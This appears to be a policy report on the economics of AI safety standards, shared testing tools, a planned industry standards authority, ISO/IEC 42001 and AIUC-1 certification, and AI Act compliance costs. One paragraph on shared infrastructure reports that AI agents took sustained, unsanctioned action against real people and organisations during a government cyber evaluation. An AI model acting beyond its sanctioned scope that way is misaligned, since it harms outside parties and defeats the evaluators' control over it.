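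The Appia Foundation plans to translate international standards into open specifications that assessors can use to check models, infrastructure and applications. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company helped found Appia and the Linux Foundation hosts it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a separate AI body called the CSAI Foundation. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance names Troy Leach to AI body*, the CSAI Foundation is meant to give companies, governments and academics a forum for AI risks, practices and trust frameworks.

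A consortium may save its members years, but each new one also needs experts from them. A developer that sends people to SC 42, Appia, the SL5 task force and an industry forum pays for four sets of meetings, some on the same topics. The groups save money overall only if they reuse each other's texts, as Appia says it intends to do.

Shared software goes further, because firms can adopt a method by running it. In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute published its evaluation toolkit, Inspect, as open-source software that anyone may use and modify. Researchers can use it to set up tests with several steps, run them on different models, score the answers and keep detailed logs. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Allaire, who led Inspect's development at the institute, presents Inspect in *Case Study* (2024) as a way to encourage collaboration on safety testing,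 particularly in the public sector.

The clearest evidence of savings comes from Apollo Research, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". These included secure sandboxes, which are closed environments where evaluators let an AI agent act. METR built its own testing platform on top of Inspect and contributes code back. The institute chose these examples to promote its product, so they can't show what a typical user saves. Apollo's switch is still better evidence than praise would be, because Apollo gave up a framework it already had.

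In June 2026 the institute added the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of the infrastructure that serious testing needs. It has five layers: "Evaluate" is the testing framework, "Isolate" contains the model during a test, "Connect" manages and records calls to model providers, "Run" gives researchers a place to work, and "Scale" provides enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models. The institute observes that every team doing this work tends to build such infrastructure from scratch and rarely documents it. In the terms used earlier, the playbook pools the cost of inventing a method.

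The AI Security Institute also offers tools that reduce the cost of applying a shared test design. One, optstop, ends a test where the results are already precise enough and spends computing power where they are still uncertain. Another, Transect, helps staff follow what an agent did during a long test. These tools save money on every model tested, whereas a shared design saves money mostly at the start.

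Taxpayers funded the original Inspect software, and more than 240 people have since contributed to it. Unlike in a committee, nobody has to vote on a change, and a firm that dislikes the result can make its own version. That freedom makes results harder to compare. Two laboratories may both use Inspect but give the model different amounts of computing time, so they still need a written agreement about settings for their scores to be comparable.

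Shared infrastructure also needs repairs. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made since and said that work remained. An organisation that built its own testing environment from the June playbook would be wise to check whether it needs the same changes. A private rival that made the same mistake probably wouldn't have published its fixes.

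### Best practice that a standards body can adopt later

Governments can also write the early drafts of a standard themselves and hand them to a standards body once they have proved useful. The British government is trying this with frontier AI. On 22 September 2026 the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with suitable transparency. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, explains how the institute will contribute.

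The institute argues that AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices for managing their risks, and that some risks now emerge during development, before a model is released. It plans to identify the most urgent technical practices and controls and develop them with companies and others. It hopes the best practice will later inform formal standards, but it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

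The British institute pays its own staff, and the developers that take part will presumably pay theirs. If the approach works, a formal committee could start with a text that engineers have already tried, which would shorten the most expensive stage. Comments and votes would still take months, as they usually do.

The institute's testing depends largely on whether companies cooperate. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the same problem among ten gaps in Britain's approach in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The problem is worse for risks that arise during development, since an outsider has to see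 what happens inside the company.

NAAIMES, the government network mentioned earlier, already does this work internationally, and its evaluation guidance was its first document of this kind. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network has ten members, including Kenya and the European Union, and completed the guidance in July 2026. That was about two years after the network was created, so this route also takes time. The members saved some effort by building on an existing NIST document, and they split up the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, Canada's about how much evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to do with limited resources. The French advice is to identify the decision a test will inform, then begin with cheap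 tests and go deeper only if they find something.

Governments also have to choose which countries to draft standards with. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers three groupings: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety, a group that includes both the United States and China, and a globally inclusive one. A small group of allies can probably agree sooner and share more sensitive information. But if China's developers use different methods, a company selling both in China and in the allied countries may have to prove the same thing twice.

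### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan for a single body that would do much of this work. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for the United States to create an organisation, modelled on FINRA, to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that funding would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", to attract first-rate staff and pay for computing power.

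The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began discussing the body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

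Government oversight was part of the original idea. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed strengthening the government's testing centre as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. The White House then considered a regulator run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order, but the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the same reporting, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new regulation. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

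This history makes it less likely that the companies invented the Authority to keep the government out, though they may have come to like the arrangement. OpenAI later promised to build a voluntary effort "with or without government support". The government could also become involved again, since the White House's plan for its Accord on Super Intelligence allows for an industry self-regulatory organisation.

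According to 李, the Authority would have four main tasks. It would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. It would also approve independent auditors, which matters if one audit is to satisfy many customers. The reporting rules look like the cheapest to pool, because companies could agree on one form and one definition of an incident without revealing how their models work. Testing would cost far more, and most of the cost would recur with each model.

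The working group has not settled whether the Authority should run tests itself. CAISSI, the government centre, already tests some frontier models, but part of the group doubts that it has the resources for increasingly complex work, and some want to add further tests. The two bodies could divide the testing, with CAISSI covering dangers that involve classified information and the Authority covering the rest. Industry would then pay for tests that the public budget can't cover. If both ran much the same tests, developers would have to prepare their models and staff twice, which would raise the costs that the Authority exists partly to share.

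It is also unclear who would have to take part. People close to the plan don't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them if their models reached certain capabilities, judged by benchmarks the Authority would write. The Authority has no fixed membership rules yet, so nobody can say how many firms would share the bill. Three large members could agree fairly easily, but each would pay a great deal. Adding members would bring in more money but make agreement harder.

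The founders seem to want political cover from both parties, judging by the names under discussion. These include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

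### Critics and defenders

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who gets to write them. Gomez has an obvious interest in raising this concern because he competes with these companies, but it has merit, since the founders would help decide which rivals their standards cover. 李 reports similar worries that developers of open models might have to follow standards they had no part in writing. Competition law may limit what the founders can agree on.

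Others object to self-regulation itself. Bill Gates has said that it is not enough for AI, according to Stan. The advocacy group ARI wants a federal regulator to set the standards, drawing on industry practice, the government's technical analysis and independent research. It also proposes a rule that standards can never be lowered. An industry body could adopt the same rule, but its members could repeal it when it became expensive.

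The main arguments for the Authority are speed and money. Frontier developers already have the engineers and computers, and three companies can start before Congress passes a law. OpenAI presents national standards as one part of a larger system, and its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reporting across countries, led by the United States.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. The company wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It says governments should build on standards already emerging in industry but keep authority over the requirements. This would preserve much of the saving from having industry draft the standards, while leaving the final decision to governments, which don't sell AI models.

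The comparison with FINRA supports the critics' case more than the founders'. FINRA is private, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it and reviews its rules, and FINRA's board has more public members than industry ones. A body without government oversight would copy FINRA's industry funding but not the main check on FINRA. The founders have not said how their body would enforce its standards.

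Alternatively, the government could license several private bodies and let developers choose among them. Competition could hold down fees and encourage better methods. But each body would need its own staff and tests, which would lose part of the saving from pooling. Developers might also choose the most lenient body.

### How it would differ from the Frontier Model Forum

The same three companies and Microsoft already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.

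The Frontier Model Forum mostly publishes explanations of good practice. Its *Issue Brief* on security, for example, recommends combining the ordinary measures that protect any software company with new ones for the particular risks of frontier models. A Forum technical report on capability assessments describes an uplift test for biological weapons, in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack. A developer that reads this gets the basic design for free but still has to settle the details.

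Publications like these are cheap to produce and available to firms that never joined, and members don't have to follow them. The Authority would have to be more exact, since an auditor can't check a company against general advice, and its members would have to agree on details that the Forum can leave open. It would also need a much larger budget if it ran tests, because computing power and specialist testers cost more than reports.

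The two bodies could complement each other if the Forum explained new practices and the Authority turned the proven ones into requirements. But their memberships differ. Meta joined the Forum and would probably not be in the Authority's first round, while Microsoft helped found the Forum but is not one of the three companies behind the new plan. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the underlying problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry. The founders could address this doubt by publishing a budget and a first standard, neither of which was in the plan reported in September.

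## How certification lets one audit serve many customers

Customers can't tell how safe an AI product is by looking at it, so each one asks the developer. Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software for businesses, used to answer these questions by hand. Voica's *Audits, not essays* describes purchases that took months while customers questioned the company's legal and security teams. They asked how Synthesia detects and reports incidents and which outside suppliers handle which data, and they wanted proof that someone had audited its controls. With certification, a developer can answer many such questions once for every customer that trusts the certificate.

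### Counting the audits saved

If 20 developers sell to 500 customers and every customer checks every developer, that makes 10,000 checks. If each developer hires one certification body and all the customers accept its certificate, 20 audits are enough. Few customers consider every supplier, so 10,000 is an upper limit, but replacing even 1,000 checks with 20 audits would be a large saving.

The saving depends heavily on customers trusting the certificates. If 100 of the 500 customers ignore them and keep checking every developer themselves, they still make 20 × 100 = 2,000 checks on top of the 20 audits. If all 500 trust certificates but disagree about which one, and each developer needs three, the total is 60 audits. A few competing schemes therefore add much less work than a minority of customers who trust none of them.

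An audit costs more than a questionnaire, though. Prices are hard to compare because certifiers quote each client separately. AuditXYZ's *ISO 42001*, an anonymous online guide, gives a typical cost of $30,000 to $200,000 for the main AI certificate, which is a rough indication at best. At those prices, 20 audits would cost between $600,000 and $4 million, or $60 to $400 for each of the 10,000 checks they replace. A check that takes a day of skilled work on each side probably costs more than $400, so certification would save money even at the top of the range. But a developer with only ten customers could pay $20,000 per customer for a certificate, and might do better to answer the questionnaires.

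The developer pays for the audit, and its customers get much of the benefit. This shifts some of the cost from customers to the developer, but it also pools the cost, because the total falls. The developer gains too if certification helps it sell faster. Voica reports that certification sped up Synthesia's sales significantly, although he is the company's head of corporate affairs and gives no figures.

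Customers will drop their own checks only if the certificate covers the product they are buying and the risks that worry them. They also need a competent auditor who gains nothing from a pass, and some reason to think the result still holds a year later. Finally, they have to know which certificates deserve attention. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that are unsure which AI standards to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance.

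### ISO/IEC 42001 from scope to renewal

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, has come closest to a certificate that customers everywhere recognise. It requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, according to CEPA, a policy research organisation. NSAI, the Irish standards authority, which also sells certification, tells applicants to compare their current practice with the standard and close the gaps before asking for a quotation. Preparation takes most of the time. Elevate Consult's *Final Audit Evidence Collection for ISO 42001 AIMS* estimates 4 to 12 months from the first gap assessment to the certificate, while the main audit visit usually takes days.

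The company proposes the certificate's scope, which might be its whole business or one cloud service. It records the controls it applies in a statement of applicability. The certifier can accept the scope only if it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, according to NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body that reproduces the international rules for certifiers. But a company with many AI systems can still leave some out. CEPA reports that AWS, Google and Microsoft have certified parts of their AI operations. A hospital that buys from one of them should therefore read the scope before relying on the certificate.

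The first audit has two stages. In Stage 1 the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for Stage 2. In Stage 2 they check whether the system works in practice and whether staff follow the company's own policies. They interview people, watch processes and sample records, and at the end they must tell the company that sampling leaves some uncertainty. The company has to correct any major failure before it gets a certificate. If the certifier can't verify the correction within six months, it must repeat Stage 2. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to certify the company.

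The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two and a full renewal audit in the third. An audit's length depends mainly on how many people, including contractors, work on AI within the scope. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives the usual number of auditor days, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* puts each surveillance audit at a third of the length of the initial audit. Together they give the following estimates for a company that designs, develops and deploys its own AI products.

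| People in scope | Initial audit (days) | Each surveillance audit (days) | Total before renewal (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 14.2 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 4.3 | 21.7 |

Certifiers adjust these figures for factors such as sensitive uses and complicated systems. The largest group in the table has at least 12 times as many people as the smallest but needs only 2.6 times as many auditor days. Much of the cost of an audit is therefore fixed.

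An AI developer can release several models between yearly visits. Z.ai's two releases in 2026 were 59 days apart, a pace that would produce about six models a year. A developer must tell its certifier promptly about major changes to its management system, but a new model built under the same procedures may not count as a major change.

### Who checks the auditors

In July 2025 ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for certifiers that audit AI management systems. The standard costs 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025). It requires auditors to have at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least a year related to AI. They also need 24 hours of training and some experience auditing other management systems. During a transition period, a lead auditor may count information-security audits in place of AI ones, which suggests that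 experienced AI auditors are scarce.

These minimums suit an audit of procedures. They are low for judging whether a frontier developer has tested properly for a dangerous capability, although the audit team may bring in technical experts. If a client wants to withhold source code or other confidential material, the certifier must decide whether it can still audit properly, and must refuse to go ahead if it can't.

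The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out a client's internal audits either, and the final draft from ISO/IEC (2025) specifically forbids doing so under another name, such as "inspection".

In the UK, the national accreditation body, UKAS, checks whether certifiers follow these rules. In a 2025 pilot, its assessors watched audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. By September, seven certifiers were close to finishing and 12 more had applied. BSI, the British standards body, was the first to be accredited. CEPA dates the accreditation to January 2026, but BSI (2025) had announced it on 17 November. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) calls it the world's first, although BSI already had a Dutch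 accreditation. ISOQAR, another British certifier, had followed by March, as Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported.

Companies began obtaining ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in 2024, before UKAS had accredited anyone to issue them, and BSI warned of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited auditors. As a certifier, BSI had an obvious interest in saying so, but customers need some way to tell a careful auditor from a careless one. Accreditation still involves some duplication, since three national bodies have now approved BSI for the same standard, including an American one in March (BSI, 2026).

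### What the certificate leaves out

CEPA lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS and IBM among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. An outside auditor has found that each company has a working process for managing AI risks within the certified scope. The certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude. The certifier must print on the certificate that the holder may not use it to label products or services.

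Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, examined how ISO/IEC 42001 treats hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The standard doesn't mention them. Its closest control requires organisations to define and document how they verify and validate their systems. The standard requires reliability testing but sets no score that a system must reach, so two developers could both qualify with products that hallucinate at very different rates.

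This matters less to some customers than to others. Voica argues that the companies buying Synthesia's software worry mainly about familiar risks such as privacy and information security, which a management system can do much to control. He accepts that frontier developers may need different rules. A customer worried about a model's dangerous capabilities would need evidence about the model itself.

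### Tests that insurers can use

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, bases its certificate on tests of the product. Its standard, AIUC-1, applies mainly to AI agents that businesses use. When the company launched, its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies should test AI, saying, "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with ISO/IEC 42001.

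| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | How an organisation manages AI | Security, safety and reliability of AI agents |
| Test results | Requires testing, with no pass mark | Sets scores that the product must reach |
| Hallucinations | No specific control | Specific safeguards and outside tests |
| Updates to the standard | Probably every five years | Every quarter |

Three people who worked on this comparison, including its lead author, are AIUC employees. They disclose this and acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome, and that its requirements keep changing. Quarterly updates can keep the tests useful, but they may also make certified companies change their products or paperwork.

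Certification includes thousands of simulated attacks on the product, based on real incidents, with new tests added at least every quarter, according to Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that a company with AI governance already in place could qualify in 5 to 10 weeks. The estimate for ISO/IEC 42001 is 4 to 12 months, but that includes building the management system.

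Insurers can use audit results to decide whom to cover. As Trout and colleagues explain, a recognised certificate lets underwriters, who decide whether to insure a risk and at what price, sort applications faster and spend less on individual assessments. Test scores can also help set the price, because AI changes too quickly for insurers to rely on past claims. According to *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, qualified for its insurance policy through AIUC-1 certification, which required more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

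Insurers have a reason to care whether the tests work, because they pay for accidents the tests fail to predict. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires. It wrote standards and tested products, and building codes later required products certified by bodies like it. Trout and colleagues point to its standard for devices that cut the power when a wire sparks, which became part of the US electrical code in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 a year in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. These figures measure fires rather than certificates issued, but they are only weak evidence for the standard because much else changed in American homes over those years.

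The insurer's interest has limits, however. Trout and colleagues report that policies written specifically for AI currently pay out at most $50 million, so an insurer loses no more on such a policy from a billion-dollar disaster than from a $50 million one. Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying foundation model, because one failure could hit thousands of policyholders at once. AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply those models. A bank can learn something useful from an AIUC-1 audit about a customer-service agent, but much less about the frontier model the agent runs on.

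AIUC-1 may also add to the number of audits. Fieldguide holds an AIUC-1 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's report on a company's security controls. If all 20 developers in the earlier example did the same, they would need 60 audits. They could save some work by reusing evidence, and ISO/IEC's final draft allows a product certifier to rely on an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate "to avoid double tests". In October, the American accountants' body partnered with AIUC to offer certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

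### Why a certified developer may stop at the minimum

Cheaper proof is useful, but certified products don't necessarily cause less harm. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) built a mathematical model of what they call proxy compliance, in which a developer meets every visible requirement but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

The model has a developer, a customer and a regulator that follows a fixed rule. Events happen in this order:

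1. The developer chooses how auditable to make its product and how much mitigation to do, meaning work that lowers the chance of harm.
2. The customer sees both choices. It buys if auditability reaches a required floor, such as a certificate, and then decides how closely to monitor the product.
3. Harm either occurs or doesn't. If it occurs and there is usable evidence, the regulator penalises the developer.

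The developer has no reason to exceed the minimum level of auditability, because the customer buys once it reaches that level. Further auditability costs money and makes the regulator more likely to find evidence against the developer, without bringing in more sales.

The developer does some mitigation because less harm means fewer penalties, but it counts only the penalties it expects to pay. If one harm in five leaves usable evidence, the developer expects to pay for about a fifth of the harm it causes, so it spends much less on prevention than society would want. Customer monitoring helps by producing more evidence. But customers monitor less when switching suppliers is expensive, because they can do little with what they find.

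In the numerical example, harm has a probability of 0.6 without mitigation, and each unit of mitigation *e* lowers it by the same amount. The best level for society is 0.6, which removes the harm entirely. The floor for auditability is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With *m* for monitoring, *s* for the cost of switching and Δ for the extra risk of penalties that independent audits create, the developer and the customer settle where both of these equations hold:

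*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*)/(1 + *m*) + Δ

*m* = (0.6 − *e*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*)/(1 + *s*)

If the first equation gives more than 0.6, mitigation stops at 0.6 because no harm is left to prevent. Burnat and Davidson solve the equations for three settings.

| Setting | Switching cost *s* | Independent audits Δ | Monitoring *m* | Mitigation *e* | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
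| Switching is easier, no independent audits | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Switching is easier, with independent audits | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Easier switching cuts the chance of harm by about a quarter, and independent audits provide the rest of the reduction. Burnat and Davidson calculate that a Δ of about 0.42 is enough in this example, whatever the switching cost. That Δ is roughly what the developer would face if independent auditors caught 42% of harms that nobody else could prove.

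In this model, the certificate's floor also improves safety. In the first setting, mitigation is about 0.09 with a floor of zero and 0.23 with a floor of 0.2, because a more auditable product leaves more evidence. A floor of about 0.92 would raise mitigation to 0.6 without any independent audits.

### What the model assumes

Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and didn't estimate them from data. Their model has one developer and one round, so the developer can't lose a good reputation or win customers from a less careful rival. Everyone in the model also knows from the start how risky the product is.

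The most important assumption is that the customer sees how much mitigation the developer has done but bases its decision to buy only on auditability. This nearly guarantees that the developer will do only the minimum. If some customers paid more for a safer product, the developer would have a reason to do more. Still, certification carries a real risk that customers will behave as assumed, because a purchasing department that accepts a certificate instead of asking its own questions may stop looking for anything better.

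The model also assumes that the floor requires developers to be auditable, which fits ISO/IEC 42001 better than AIUC-1. A scheme with pass marks, such as AIUC-1, directly requires some mitigation, at least for the failures it tests. A developer could still do only the minimum, or prepare its product for the known tests and neglect other dangers.

Burnat and Davidson suggest testing the model's predictions by comparing similar sectors that adopted purchasing requirements at different times, to see whether harm fell as paperwork increased. They also predict that independent access would narrow the gap between the performance developers report and the performance outsiders measure. Until someone tests these predictions, the model is a good reason to doubt that certification is enough, but it can't show how often certified developers stop at the minimum.

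### When the developer pays the auditor

In the model, an independent audit is one the developer can't weaken. Commercial certification only partly fits this, since the developer chooses the certifier, pays it and proposes the scope. A certifier with a reputation for failing clients might lose them to a more lenient competitor. Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and the firms they audit can share an interest in looking rigorous, and that such an audit adds little to Δ.

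The international rules deal with some of this, although the client still pays the certifier. NABCB's checklist requires certifiers to show that financial pressure doesn't affect their judgement. A certifier that has done internal audits for a company should normally wait at least two years before certifying it, and the same gap applies to consultants who move into auditing.

A certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but it generally keeps its findings confidential. Customers therefore can't distinguish a developer that passed easily from one that barely passed. Publishing a summary of the findings would help, although some developers might then look for a certifier that finds fewer problems.

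Under AIUC-1, AIUC's staff help the client fix its gaps and then run the technical tests, according to Schellman, an audit firm that certifies against the standard. Schellman carries out the final audit and gives no advice. The separate auditor is a safeguard, but AIUC still tests products that its own staff helped to prepare, against a standard that it wrote. ISO/IEC 42006 wouldn't let a certifier combine advice and auditing this way. Insurers also have a conflict of interest. Trout and colleagues note that a lapsed certificate can give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim, so an insurer might favour requirements that are easy to breach.

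Most of the remedies Burnat and Davidson discuss reduce the developer's control over the evidence. Independent auditors would have a right to access the system and publish what they find. Mandatory incident reports would give regulators another source of evidence, provided that companies file them and someone follows them up. Liability tied to the harm itself would give developers a reason to prevent it even when audits are weak. If customers could switch products more easily, they would have more reason to monitor the one they use.

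Licensing several private bodies instead of relying on a single authority could help too. In the version Trout and colleagues describe, governments can revoke the licences, so the bodies would have more to lose from a lenient audit. A levy like FINRA's could pay for audits from a common fund, and someone other than the developer could choose the auditor. Both arrangements would cost money to run, but they could keep most of the saving from replacing 10,000 checks with 20 audits.

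Customers could also hire the auditor themselves. Even at $200,000, an audit split among 500 customers would cost each of them $400, and the auditor would then work for the people who rely on the result. But each customer would prefer to let the others pay. A developer can't free ride in the same way because it needs a certificate in its own name. This probably helps explain why developers usually pay.

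## Which developers gain and which pay more

Developers usually pay for their own certificates, and the smallest developers spend the largest share of their revenue on them. If meeting a standard costs every developer $2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a firm earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $10 million.

Sharing safety work can help a small firm more than a large one, relative to revenue. If a common method cuts each firm's cost from $2 million to $500,000, a firm with $10 billion in revenue saves 0.015% of its revenue, while a firm with $10 million saves 15%. This assumes the small firm would have done the work anyway. If it would have done nothing, the standard costs it 5% of its revenue and leaves it worse off, though the public may get a safer product.

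A large firm can profit from a standard that raises its own costs if the standard also drives small rivals out of the market. For example, if the firm spends $2 million to comply and earns an extra $5 million in profit from those rivals' former customers, it gains $3 million. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The firm may also sincerely want safer AI, so its support for a standard is weak evidence of its motives.

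### The argument over what the AI Act would cost

Estimates of compliance costs depend heavily on which firms a rule covers and how much of the required work they already do. The EU's AI Act set off a long dispute about both. Before proposing the Act, the European Commission paid for a study, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). It is best known for its estimate that meeting every requirement would add about 17% to the cost of a high-risk AI system.

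In July 2021 a think tank critical of the AI Act used the Commission's own material to estimate the Act's cost. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (Center for Data Innovation, 2021) put the cost to European businesses at €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years, not counting the investments that firms would give up.

CEPS (2021), the Brussels research institute that led the Commission's study, replied that the 17% figure applied only to firms that did not already meet any of the requirements. It expected the heavy duties to cover about 10% of AI systems. The Center had written that the Act would treat more than a third of the economy's non-financial sectors, by value, as high-risk. That figure measures whole sectors rather than AI systems, and a single hospital can use AI both to diagnose patients and to order stationery.

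As a rough calculation, suppose companies spend €100 billion on AI. If the 17% applies to 35% of that spending, the cost is €5.95 billion. If it applies to 10%, the cost is €1.7 billion, or €850 million if firms already do half of the required work. The highest figure is seven times the lowest, although all three assume the same 17% compliance cost. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's report, agreed that the debate centered on the share of systems that would count as high-risk, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

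The two sides also disagreed about small firms. The Center said that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product if it needed a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for keeping products up to standard. CEPS had estimated that such a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The highest setup cost plus one year's maintenance is €401,400, so the Center's number was reasonable as a maximum but misleading as a typical cost. An EU official told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 came from an expert who was thinking of a 100-person medical-device company starting from scratch.

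Commission staff left this cost out of their impact assessment because they believed most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. A medical-device maker may have them, but a start-up with one product is much less likely to.

Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that the €400,000 would take 40% of the profit of a firm with €10 million in turnover and a 10% profit margin. But most of that is a one-off cost. On CEPS's figures, the firm would pay €110,000 to €137,400 a year, or 11% to 14% of its profit, if the set-up cost were spread over five years. CEPS pointed out that a second product costs less because the firm can reuse the procedures.

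Intellera (2022) showed how far the choice of method can move the answer for a single small or medium-sized company.

| Method | Total cost | Share of revenue | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI market's value | €3,977,779 | 17.3% | 70.6 |
| Based on research and development | €610,947 | 2.7% | 10.8 |
| Alternative proposed by Intellera | €301,200 | 1.3% | 2.75 |
| The same, with shared EU facilities | €229,444 | 1.0% | 2.02 |

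These percentages imply that the company earns about €23 million a year. A company of that size could hardly assign 70 people to comply with one law, so the first method probably doesn't suit it. Intellera called its alternative a first attempt that still needed testing against real firms.

The old numbers still circulate, as in The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which has the Center's five-year total in its title. The piece says a firm with 50 workers could pay €320,000 to €600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards, well above CEPS's range.

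When the Commission proposed simplifying its digital rules in November 2025, it estimated that the whole package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It also estimated that extending the AI Act's concessions for small firms to companies with up to 750 employees would save at least €225 million a year. The €5 billion isn't comparable to the Center's €31 billion because it covers rules on data and cybersecurity as well as AI.

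### What frontier developers would pay

Cost estimates for frontier developers are scarcer and older. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (December 2023) estimated the cost of the duties that the European Parliament was then proposing for general-purpose models, including internal and outside evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system. The Future Society assumed San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months on each model, and a second outside evaluation after the model failed the first. The estimated cost was 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital needed to build the model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model.

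Those assumptions were meant to be pessimistic, but frontier models have changed a great deal since 2023. Five people working for three months could do only a small part of the testing that developers now run for dangerous capabilities. The estimate also covers compliance but not the engineering behind it. Nevo put the cost of data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states at tens of billions of dollars, many times the cost of any audit.

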